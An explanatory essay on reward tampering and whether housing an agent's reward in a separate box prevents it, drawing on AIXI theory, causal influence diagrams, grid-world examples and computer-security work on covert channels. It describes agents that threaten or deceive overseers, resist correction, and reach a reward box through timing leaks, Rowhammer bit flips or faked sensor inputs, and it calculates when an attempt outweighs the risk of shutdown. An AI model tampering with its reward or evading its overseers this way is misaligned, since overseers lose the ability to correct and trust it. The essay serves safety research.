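# Reward tampering and side-channel attacks on a separate reward box

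## What is a reward box, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A reward box is a device, separate from an AI agent, that computes the agent's reward and passes on or displays only the resulting number. It is meant for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. Such a system has a reason to interfere with whatever produces its reward, which is a worry if the system is very capable. If a person hands out the rewards, that person is the obvious target, because people give in to threats and believe lies. The box is meant to avoid this problem by replacing the person with a device that only does arithmetic and so can't be threatened or deceived.

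In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch briefly doubted that this would be enough. She was then a new visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wrote that a capable agent might reprogram the box or find a side channel, and that we would hardly blame it for doing so. A side channel is an unintended physical or informational route by which a system leaks information or can be influenced from outside.

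### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

A reinforcement-learning agent works in cycles. In each cycle, it outputs an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, given everything it has done and received so far. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the agent's lifetime, so an agent may accept a poor reward now for better ones later.

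Hutter (2007) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the agent gets a separate reward because people will eventually be the environment it communicates with, and they want to dictate to it what is good and what is wrong. In the simplest version, the reward is either 1 for good or 0 for bad.

Rewards appeal to designers because scoring a result is often easier than explaining how to reach it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Nobody tells the agent which squares to visit. But this approach relies on the machinery that produces the score, which Everitt and colleagues call the reward process. It contains an implemented reward function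 (the program or mechanism that turns inputs into a reward), the sensors that feed this function, and sometimes a way for the user to update it. A reward box is one way to house that machinery.

Heinisch's remark was about AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI maximises expected reward in an unknown environment, assuming only that some computer program could generate that environment. It is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but theorists study it to see what maximising reward leads to when an agent's intelligence is not limited by computing power. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still treats AIXI as the standard approach to general reinforcement learning.

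In each cycle AIXI takes the action that comes next under the policy

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \sum_{q}\,2^{-\ell(q)}\;V(p,q)$$

Here $p$ is a policy that agrees with the agent's past actions. Each $q$ is a candidate environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum runs over every program that would have produced exactly the inputs the agent has received so far. The length of the program in bits is $\ell(q)$, so the factor $2^{-\ell(q)}$ favours simpler explanations. A program of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024, and a program of 12 bits has a quarter of that. $V(p,q)$ is the total reward, $r_k + \dots + r_m$, that the agent would collect from the present cycle $k$ to its last cycle $m$ if it followed policy $p$ in environment $q$. The "arg max" picks out the policy with the largest weighted sum.

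The rewards $r_k$ to $r_m$ are entries in the agent's own input. The formula has no term for a task, a person's wishes or a state of the world that the designer meant to reward. Hutter describes the agent and the environment as two machines that share one tape for actions and one for inputs, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot read. So even without a reward box, AIXI receives the reward only as a number and has to guess how it was produced.

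AIXI's candidate programs may well describe how the reward depends on things in the world, and a good description helps it predict the next reward. But AIXI's formula contains no preference for those things over the reward number. Heinisch pictures this as AIXI making a set of bars on a screen as tall as it can, by any means available. The bars in this image are connected to nothing, which overstates the case a little.

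### Bob, the button and the box

The passage begins with a human called Bob, who presses a button whenever he wants to reward AIXI. The designer hopes the agent will further Bob's goals, since Bob presses more often when he is content. But the agent maximises the reward it gets from the presses, and each press brings the same reward whether Bob is grateful or frightened. Heinisch argues that a sufficiently smart AIXI will figure out that it can threaten Bob, deceive him, or get another human to replace him.

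She then replaces Bob with a small box that computes the reward and a screen that displays it. This helps because the agent no longer has anyone to frighten or mislead. But the box is still part of the world the agent acts in, so Heinisch replies that the agent might reprogram it or find what she calls a "side channel attack". In computer security, this term usually means stealing a secret through physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or power use, without breaking the code itself. Heinisch does not name a particular channel, but her phrase must cover ways of influencing the box as well as spying on it, because learning the box's secrets would not by itself raise the number on the screen.

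The last step is about what we should think of the agent, rather than what it would do. Heinisch writes that, intuitively, you probably wouldn't even blame it, because "people try to game the system all the time".

The post has only one sentence about the box and another about blame. It includes no model of a box, no worked attack and no proof, and its wording is cautious throughout ("might", "intuitively", "probably"). The two sentences only serve to motivate Heinisch's proposal to replace AIXI's reward with a utility function, which scores whole histories of actions and inputs, so it would be unfair to treat them as a finished argument. But they combine three claims that need quite different kinds of support.

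- **The incentive survives.** Moving the calculation into a box leaves the agent with as much reason to interfere as before. This is a claim about what follows from maximising a number, and for idealised agents one can settle it with mathematics.
- **A way in exists.** A capable enough agent can reach the box. No theorem about AIXI shows this. It depends on the hardware, the software, the people who maintain them and the abilities of the agent, and Heinisch herself claims only that it might be possible.
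- **Blame is misplaced.** This is a moral claim, and it could be wrong even if the agent has both the motive and the means.

Reward tampering requires both an agent with an incentive to change its reward and a flaw in the box that lets it, so neither is a safety problem on its own.

One commenter on Heinisch's post came close to making the case for the box. The commenter argued that any machine that selects its behaviour by a computed measure will alter that measure, whatever its designers call it, if it is physically able to and can learn that it benefits from doing so. The practical answer is to limit what the machine can reach and what it can find out. The human skull is the precedent, a kind of reward box that keeps the hardware of our rewards where we cannot easily reach it, and it has worked for most people. But the same commenter expected a machine that fully understood its own goal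 to overcome any such barrier.

### Tampering and gaming

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which is the number it would receive if the reward tracked what the designer wanted. A designer who uses a reward box hopes the two will match, but they can differ in two ways.

Reward gaming exploits a flaw in how someone specified the reward, while the reward process itself works as built. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found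 an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. The game counted every point correctly, and the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

An agent tampers with its reward when it raises the observed reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical example based on a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its score directly, without earning any points.

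A reward box helps only against tampering. If OpenAI had put the CoastRunners scoring program in a reward box, the boat would still have gone in circles, because the program would still have rewarded the wrong behavior.

The border between the two is less clear than the examples suggest. In Everitt and colleagues' definition of reward function tampering, the user assumes that certain conditions will hold and make the implemented reward function match the intended one. Typically, these include that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not influence the feedback that trains the function. The agent tampers when it causes one of these conditions to fail. Whether an action counts as tampering therefore depends on the user's assumptions, and users often leave some of these unstated.

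Tampering comes in two forms. Reward-function tampering changes the implemented reward function or its output. Input tampering leaves the function as it is and feeds it false information about the world. The extreme case is the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Heinisch's lines include both forms. An agent that deceives Bob tampers with his inputs. Threatening Bob forces his output and replacing him swaps the function, so both are reward-function tampering. Reprogramming the little box is the plainest example of reward-function tampering, while a side channel might be used for either form.

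Older writing calls much of this "wireheading", but the word has too many senses to be a good guide to what a reward box would protect against. It goes back to 1954 experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran wires into the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to send a current through them. The rats preferred the lever to food. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, records two senses of the word in AI. In one, an agent deludes itself about the rewards it gets from the environment; in the other, it manipulates or threatens the humans who supply them. Everitt and colleagues mention the word in connection with changes to the reward program or its output.

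### Where the worry came from

For a fuller analysis, Heinisch refers readers to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey begins from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which very intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves, so that the fate of human values afterwards depends on the machines' goals. He argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which does not match human goals. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises the argument by saying that such agents will modify their environments to maximise what their designers wrote down, without accomplishing what the designers intended. The objection is to the agent's aim, so housing the reward process more securely would not answer it. This view soon became common. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an essay from the same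 period, leaves reinforcement learners out of its account of advanced AI, noting in a footnote that such an agent may hijack its own reward function.

Years earlier, in a text dated January 2003, Hutter remarked that a clever enough agent could get more reward by threatening or psychologically manipulating the people who train it, whom he calls its "teachers". He considers this a general problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not one specific to AIXI. Heinisch's Bob is a teacher in this sense.

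Hutter also considers a situation with no humans to manipulate, where the reward serves the agent's survival. He allows that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback" there, but expects that it won't, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He says most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

The comparison with drugs holds only if the hack harms the agent. Suppose AIXI has 100 cycles left, can receive a reward of at most 1 per cycle, and gets 0.6 per cycle without tampering, for a total of 60. It will avoid a hack that gives the maximum reward for ten cycles and then destroys it, because that yields only 10. But a hack that gives the maximum reward and leaves the agent running yields 100, so AIXI will choose it. The restraint Hutter predicts therefore lasts only while tampering threatens the agent's future rewards.

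## Why does separating the reward computation leave the incentive in place?

Putting the reward computation in a box limits what the agent can see, but the agent's actions can still affect the reward. An agent that maximises its observed reward therefore has an incentive to tamper whenever tampering would yield more reward than doing the task. Everitt and colleagues formalise this argument with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how decisions, chance events and rewards can affect one another.

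### Three paths from action to reward

In these diagrams, a square is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward, and a circle is anything else that matters, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. Dotted arrows, called information links, lead only into decisions and show what the agent knows when it decides.

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, the observed reward at time $t$ is

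$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world, for example where the rocks and diamonds are. $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the implemented reward function, which determines how much reward each state brings. The intended reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is the setting the designer wanted. $\Theta_t$ can change from one step to the next, and the change may depend on the agent's action, so the model covers both a user who corrects the reward function and an agent that interferes with it.

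A second version of the model adds sensors, so the reward function receives an observation $O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^{O}_t)$ instead of having direct access to the state. The observation function $O$ describes how the observation depends on the state, and its setting $\Theta^{O}_t$ can change too, as when someone tapes a picture over a camera lens.

Between them, the two versions contain three kinds of path from an action to a reward:

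- Action → state → reward. The agent pushes a diamond into the goal area and its reward goes up. The designer wants the agent to use this path.
- Action → $\Theta$ → reward. The agent changes the setting of the reward function, which is reward-function tampering.
- Action → observation function → observation → reward. The agent changes what the sensors report, which is input tampering.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a matching result for diagrams with a single decision. It defines an agent as having an incentive to control a variable if a different action could change the expected reward through its effect on that variable alone. A diagram allows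 such an incentive exactly when a path leads from the decision through the variable to a reward.

The theorem shows only that an incentive is possible. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, but in a particular case the effect may be zero. A designer might draw an arrow from the agent's actions to $\Theta$ to be cautious, even though the agent cannot change the setting. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but never prove that one exists. They formally claim only that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper.

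A proof that the agent has no incentive to influence the reward box assumes that the diagram includes every causal route. A side channel is by definition a route that nobody intended, so the designer's diagram will probably leave it out. The proof's conclusion could then be false for the actual hardware, even if it follows from the diagram.

### Rocks and diamonds

To show that the incentive really is present in some case, one has to say what the actions do. Everitt and colleagues do this with a version of their grid in which the agent can change its own reward function. The observed reward is

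$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each of the two settings is either +1 or −1 and has its own square on the grid. A setting flips whenever the agent steps on its square. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. A user stands on another square. When the agent visits the user, the settings change to the intended ones, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designer assumes that the agent will not bypass the user and will stay off the two settings squares.

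The agent can get more reward by breaking these assumptions. An optimal agent makes both settings +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 at each step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. This gap can widen as the agent collects more.

Avoiding the user also counts as tampering here, even if the agent never touches the settings, because it preserves a mistake the user would have corrected. Sealing the reward box completely would prevent anyone from fixing such mistakes, so an agent whose box wrongly rewards rocks would keep collecting them. The designer therefore has a reason to leave some way of changing the settings, and the agent may then have a reason to use it or block it.

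### What hiding the box removes

Suppose the designer hides the two settings and shows the agent only the grid and the reward. In the diagram, this removes the information links from $\Theta$ to the agent's decisions, which is also how Everitt and colleagues represent an unknown reward function. But the path from an action through $\Theta$ to the next reward remains, because it contains no information link.

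Secrecy makes tampering harder at first. An agent that doesn't know whether the diamond setting is +1 or −1 gains nothing on average by flipping it, because the flip is as likely to lower the reward as raise it. But suppose the agent pushes the diamond into the empty goal area and the display reads −1. The agent can then infer that the setting is −1 and that flipping it would raise the reward by 2. Pushing one rock there would reveal the other setting. The box can't prevent this by hiding the reward, because the agent needs to see it to learn what to do.

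Everitt and colleagues allow for this in their diagram of an unknown reward function. An agent that knows the reward function needs only the present state to choose its action. If the function is hidden, the agent's later decisions also depend on earlier states, actions and rewards, because these contain information about the function.

Secrecy can also give the agent a new reason to look inside the box. A variable has "value of information" if the agent could get more reward by seeing it before acting. Suppose the agent can make only one push, and the box is equally likely to give 1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, or the reverse. If the agent guesses, it gets 0 on average, but if it can read the setting first, it gets 1. A side channel that leaks the setting would therefore help the agent even if it couldn't change anything. Reading the box here helps the agent do what the box rewards,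 which may be just what the designer wants. But an agent that has learned how the box works can also tamper with it more easily.

### A box that nothing can affect

Since hiding the box leaves the causal paths in place, a designer might try to cut them. If no path led from the agent's actions to the box's output, the agent could not tamper with that output. More generally, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal account of intention, shows that without a path from a decision to an outcome, the agent cannot cause the outcome, "intentionally or otherwise".

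If nothing the agent did could affect the box, its average reward would be the same whether it moved diamonds, moved rocks or stood still. Maximising the reward would then give it no reason to do the task.

A useful box must respond to the part of the world that the agent acts on. The designer wants the agent's actions to affect the reward through the state, but not through the reward function or the sensors. In principle, the designer can protect the reward function by storing the program in memory that nobody can rewrite or replace, so that there is no arrow from the agent's actions to $\Theta$. The sensors are harder to protect because they have to face the place where the agent works. An agent that can reach the goal area may also be able to cover the camera, turn it or hold a picture in front of it.

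Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use causal diagrams to list what an agent might tamper with, including the reward function, the reward signal it outputs, the observation it takes as input, and the observation function that produces this observation. A reward box by itself encloses only the reward function. The observation still has to travel from the world to the box, and the reward signal from the box to the agent.

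Their diagrams also show that the agent would have no incentive to fake observations if the reward depended directly on the state of the world, because doing so would bring no extra reward. Majha and colleagues note that researchers often make this assumption, but that in the real world a reward always depends on some observation, which the agent may be able to corrupt. The dilemma of the isolated box therefore shows that the designer can't remove all the agent's influence, and that the influence that has to remain passes through the sensors. It does not prove that every box will fail.

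### Separate sensors

Everitt and colleagues find that giving the box its own sensors can strengthen the incentive for input tampering, even though the sensors are meant to keep the agent from controlling the box's input.

Another version of the grid illustrates input tampering. The agent sees only four squares near it, and the reward function receives the same view. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. By stepping on a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

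However, the agent looks through the same lens, so every fake diamond also hides part of the real grid from the agent. An agent that needs to see where it is going has a reason to keep its view clear, which partly offsets the gain from faking. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tape pictures over that camera and still see perfectly well. This removes the drawback of faking, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

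Separate sensors can still be worthwhile. A camera that is far away or behind a locked door may be much harder to reach, so separation can make an attempt less likely to succeed even though it makes success more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on the box and the agent.

An older thought experiment shows the same contrast between agents that lose information when they fake their inputs and agents that don't. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several kinds of agent modelled on AIXI access to a delusion box. The agent programs this box, which makes it nearly the opposite of a reward box. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the delusion box. The program can change the world's response before the agent receives it, but the initial program passes everything through unchanged.

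Three of their four agents use the delusion box:

- The reinforcement-learning agent programs it to return the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations meet a goal. It has the box produce the shortest sequence of observations that does so.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next input correctly, so it has the box produce something easy to predict.

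The fourth agent seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many candidate environments as it can. It would learn nothing about the outside world from inputs it had written itself, so it does not use the delusion box consistently.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, so they blind themselves. The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is a separate part of its input, so the agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest alone. A reward box that has its own sensors and sends the agent a single number creates a similar situation, since the agent can falsify its reward without losing any information it needs.

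Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by arguments, not as theorems with full proofs. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure as necessary that a delusion box exists. Their work is therefore good evidence about what such agents would do with an opportunity, but little evidence about how they would find one.

They then consider agents whose own code the environment can change. They argue that, in a simple case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so all it has left to do is protect the program. An agent that has broken into its reward box could therefore have a strong reason to stop people from repairing the box, rather than sitting there harmlessly as a designer might hope.

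### When an attempt pays

An incentive to tamper is different from an opportunity to tamper. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an earlier definition did not distinguish the two. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. They proposed using the term "control incentive" only when the agent has both a use for the variable and a way to affect it.

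By this standard, an agent has an incentive to control its box if the box is merely hard to reach, but not if it is truly out of reach, even though the agent would still benefit from gaining control. Judging how strong the incentive is, or whether an attempt is worth the trouble, requires numbers that a causal influence diagram doesn't provide. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

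The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose honest work earns $h = 0.7$ per step and the agent has $T$ steps left. An attempt at tampering takes $d = 10$ steps, during which the agent earns nothing. With probability $p$ it succeeds, and the agent receives the maximum reward of 1 at every remaining step. Suppose first that nobody notices if it fails, so the agent goes back to honest work. The attempt pays when

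$$(T-d)\,\bigl[p+(1-p)h\bigr]\;\ge\; hT$$

which simplifies to

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{hd}{(T-d)(1-h)}$$

Now suppose instead that a failed attempt ends all reward, perhaps because the operators shut the agent down. The agent then earns something after the attempt only if it succeeds, so the condition is

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{hT}{T-d}$$

Failure is even worse for the agent if the box subtracts 1 at every remaining step. The table gives the lowest probability of success at which an attempt raises the agent's expected reward in each case.

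| Steps left | Failure goes unnoticed | Failure ends all reward | Failure costs 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 78% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 71% | 85% |

If failure goes unnoticed, the agent risks only ten steps of reward, so with 1,000 steps left, a one-in-forty chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. If failure ends all future reward, the agent has more to lose and needs much better odds. Even then, the required chance of success falls towards $h$, or 70 percent, as the horizon gets longer.

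A better box lowers $p$ and raises $d$, but the agent still stands to gain $1 - h$ at each step. An agent with more steps left can also make up for a stronger box. If the box takes ten times as much work to attack, so that $d = 100$, an agent with 1,000 steps left has the same 26 percent threshold that an agent with 100 steps left had against the original box.

Raising the reward for honest work makes tampering less attractive, but the effect shrinks as more steps remain. If honest work earns 0.95 per step, the threshold for an unnoticed attempt with $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000$ rises from 2.4 to 19 percent. With 10,000 steps left, it falls to 1.9 percent. The agent would have nothing to gain only if honest work already earned the maximum and tampering could not raise that maximum. In one of the simulations by Majha and colleagues, tampering replaced the reward with the largest number the software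 could safely handle, about $10^{16}$.

Ring and Orseau derive a threshold of their own for the delusion box. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and $\bar r$ its expected reward per step without using one. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since they generously assume that honest work might earn the full reward of 1 if there is no delusion box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

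$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For $\bar r = 0.7$, this is 77 percent. That is close to the table's figures for an attempt whose failure ends all reward, because this argument also assigns no reward to a failed attempt. But 77 percent is an upper limit, and an agent that expects to earn only 0.7 in a world without a delusion box would start at a lower percentage.

The opposite extreme is a tampering attempt that always works and takes no time. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) includes a short proof for this case. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that no task action earns more than some $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average, and that one other action controls what the reward function measures and always earns the full reward. An agent that takes one task action and then behaves optimally earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average in the first step and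 no more than the tampering agent afterward. It therefore falls behind by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, regardless of how much it values future rewards, so the optimal agent tampers immediately in every state. The proof is simple because its assumptions leave out the delay and uncertainty that a reward box is supposed to add to tampering.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that agents are more likely to solve a task when tampering carries a penalty. Its reinforcement-learning agents could press a button to tamper with a bounded reward. With no penalty for pressing it, only 1 of 20 agents solved the task. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 did, and with penalties of 0.1 and 1, all 20 did. At 0.1, however, 7 of the 20 agents still pressed the button at least once per episode, and they learned the task more slowly than agents that had no such button.

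The researchers set that penalty themselves, as part of a simulated world, whereas a reward box could penalize only the tampering it detects. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, imagines building the reward button into the agent as a black box that punishes any attempt to modify it. The box is perhaps intelligent enough to work out what rewards people would want to give. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent that understands the situation will be motivated to take control anyway.

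The punishment works only as long as the box does. Everitt and colleagues note that even a reward function that can check everything the agent has done so far can't punish the agent once a new one has replaced it. Punishment lowers the reward for a failed attempt, as the last column of the table shows, but a successful attempt removes the punishment. Designers can avoid this by having the agent use its present reward function to judge its plans, including plans to replace that function. This changes what the agent maximises but doesn't make the box more secure.

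### Does the skull show that a box can be enough?

The commenter on Heinisch's post who compared the reward box to the skull accepted that the incentive remains, but thought that limiting what the machine can do and understand would be enough. The commenter added that ignorance also helps in people, because most of us have never had our reward system directly stimulated and don't know how good it would feel.

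The skull lowers $p$ and raises $d$, which can make honest work the better choice. An agent with a 1 percent chance of successfully tampering and 1,000 steps left will do better by working honestly, even if nobody would notice a failed attempt. A good box may therefore be enough for many agents with limited abilities and short tasks. But the protection has to increase as agents become more capable or their tasks get longer. If the same agent has 10,000 steps left, the threshold chance of success is 0.2 percent, so it will do better by trying to tamper.

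The human example also shows the limits of separation. The skull keeps people from adjusting their reward system by hand, but they have found other ways to influence it. Majha and colleagues describe hedonic drugs as directly increasing reward, and mention compulsive self-stimulation in people with electrodes implanted in their brains. Everitt and colleagues add virtual reality, which people develop partly to make their reward functions respond as if their circumstances were more interesting than they are. This is input tampering, which the skull does not prevent because the eyes and ears still have to take in information from outside.

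These examples don't show that most people would tamper if they could. Many people have access to drugs and don't take them. One reason is the harm, which Hutter's comparison already relied on. Another may be that people, unlike a pure reward maximiser, care about things other than reward. (Whether AI systems trained with rewards become pure reward maximisers is a separate question.) So the skull is weak evidence that a reward box would be secure, because people may not be trying very hard to get past the skull.

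Limiting what the agent understands is also difficult, because tampering may not require much understanding. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to tamper, and remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". The rats in the 1954 experiments knew nothing about their reward centres and only had to press the lever and notice what followed. An agent that learns by trial and error could also raise its reward by accident and then repeat what it did. The commenter's account of human ignorance has the same weakness, because the commenter says that anyone who once pressed a button wired to their reward centre would soon be unable to stop.

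Majha and colleagues tested how much an agent's abilities affect whether it tampers. They used AIXIjs, a simulator that runs an approximation of AIXI, on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. Each grid had dispensers that gave out rewards and one square that let the agent tamper. That square changed something different in each of four simulations: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation and the observation function. Agents tampered in all four. They sometimes missed the opportunity because they had limited computing power, but agents that planned far enough ahead tampered consistently.

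This supports the view that limits on an agent's ability protect a box for as long as those limits last. The evidence is modest, though. Majha and colleagues describe example runs and do not report how often agents of each strength tampered. The agents also knew the grid's layout from the start, except for the location of the dispensers, so the simulations are better evidence about planning than about discovering an unknown way into a box.

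The commenter also suggests switching off any machine that finds a way to tamper and trying again with the next version. This helps if people notice the tampering in time. A credible threat of shutdown moves the agent from the second column of the table to the third, which raises the probability of success it needs for tampering to be worthwhile from 2.4 to 71 percent when it has 1,000 steps left. But the threat doesn't deter an agent that can tamper without being noticed, and if people check only the number on the display, successful tampering will look like excellent work.

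These limits also conflict with the reason for building the agent. To carry out long and difficult tasks in the real world, an agent needs time, knowledge and the ability to act, and all of these may help it reach the box. The commenter conceded that a machine with enough understanding would get past any barrier. Everitt and colleagues similarly do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most such defences. A causal influence diagram can't confirm this engineering judgement, because whether an agent finds a way in depends on how the particular box was built.

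## How could an agent get at a box it cannot see or touch?

A reward box is a physical machine that takes time to compute, draws power and often shares parts with other machines. Any of these can carry information out of the box or let something outside change what happens inside, even if the designer gave the agent no access. Computer-security researchers have studied such routes for more than fifty years, mostly to stop programs from leaking secrets.

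### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on confidential data. The computer can stop the service from opening the customer's other files. But the service needs some data to do its work, and it is harder to stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. Lampson calls this the confinement problem.

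Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file or sending a message. Others use parts of the system that nobody thinks of as a means of communication. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so the service can signal a 1 or a 0 by holding a file open or leaving it closed. It can also send a message by slowing the whole computer down at times, which a second program can detect. This channel is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect isn't zero.

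He calls a route like the last one a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. The service can also misuse a legitimate channel. His example is the bill, which the owner has to see and in which the service can hide data. Restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but closing it completely is much harder.

The number on a reward box's display is like the bill that Lampson's service sends. The box must send the number to work, and the number depends on things the designer wants to hide. But the box's leaks are harder to interpret than those of Lampson's service, which leaks on purpose in a code it shares with its owner. An agent outside a reward box has no such help from inside and must make sense of traces the box leaves by accident.

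Lampson proposes letting the customer decide in advance what goes into every legitimate and covert channel, including the amount of the bill. The operating system then enforces this, for example by slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. A designer could similarly make a reward box release each number at a fixed moment, even if it finishes early. But nobody can fix the number itself in advance, because it has to depend on what the agent did.

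Enforcement also slows the system down. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who found that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lipner doubted that a system could hide the real time by showing each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, because users can also tell time from outside the system. A robot with its own clock could do the same. Lampson's alternative, which slows the system less, is to accept some leakage and limit how many bits per second can get out.

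He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so a designer's causal influence diagram of a box will probably lack some arrows.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) are more hopeful in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*. They compare Lampson's note with the early theoretical work on agents like AIXI, and suggest that further research could address the problems that work uncovered, as happened in computer security. They also observe that other agents can spy on or hack an agent whose computations run on pieces of its environment. A reward box also runs on pieces of the environment, so it may be vulnerable in the same way.

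### Leaks and faults

Shmatikov, in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that carries information through when something happens rather than what happens. In the best-known demonstration, from 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who carefully measures how long a computer takes to use a secret key may be able to work out the key. The attack works because the computer takes different steps for different keys, and some steps take longer, so the attacker doesn't have to break the mathematics of the cryptography. Kocher found that an attack on a vulnerable system needs little computing power and often only encrypted messages that the attacker already has.

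A reward box could leak information in the same way. Suppose its program runs an extra line of code whenever it finds a rock in the goal area. An agent with a clock could learn that the program responds to rocks, even if the display rounds away their effect on the reward.

Such a leak only lets the agent read the box's contents. To tamper with the reward function, the agent also needs a way to change them.

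In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues described one such route in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells are packed so closely that repeatedly activating one row can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits that no program wrote to. Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The effect became known as Rowhammer.

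In the grid with rocks and diamonds, a single bit could store whether a diamond counts as +1 or −1. If the box kept this bit next to memory that the agent's program used, the agent might flip it without permission to write to the box. But most flipped bits would do nothing useful or would crash the box, so the agent would benefit from a leak that revealed where the important bit was. If the box has its own memory chips, the agent can't disturb them by using other chips.

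### Around the box

The program inside the box has to process data that depends on the agent's behaviour, and a mistake in that processing can give the agent a way in. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a common programming error in which data spills out of the space set aside for it and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. They write that, for the agent, the overflow "is not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

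They expect such flaws to become more likely as the system grows more complex. A program that counts diamonds on a grid may be short enough for someone to check every line, but judging whether an office is clean probably requires a neural network, which can give badly wrong answers to inputs designed to mislead it. An agent could supply such an input without breaking into the box.

Memory and power are easier to protect. Shmatikov lists power consumption as a covert channel, and a box that runs on its own battery leaks less information to an agent connected to the mains. Separate hardware also removes the shared parts that Rowhammer and Lampson's slowdown channel rely on. The remaining attacks are harder to carry out from a distance, though an agent with a robot body might still cut the power or heat the box.

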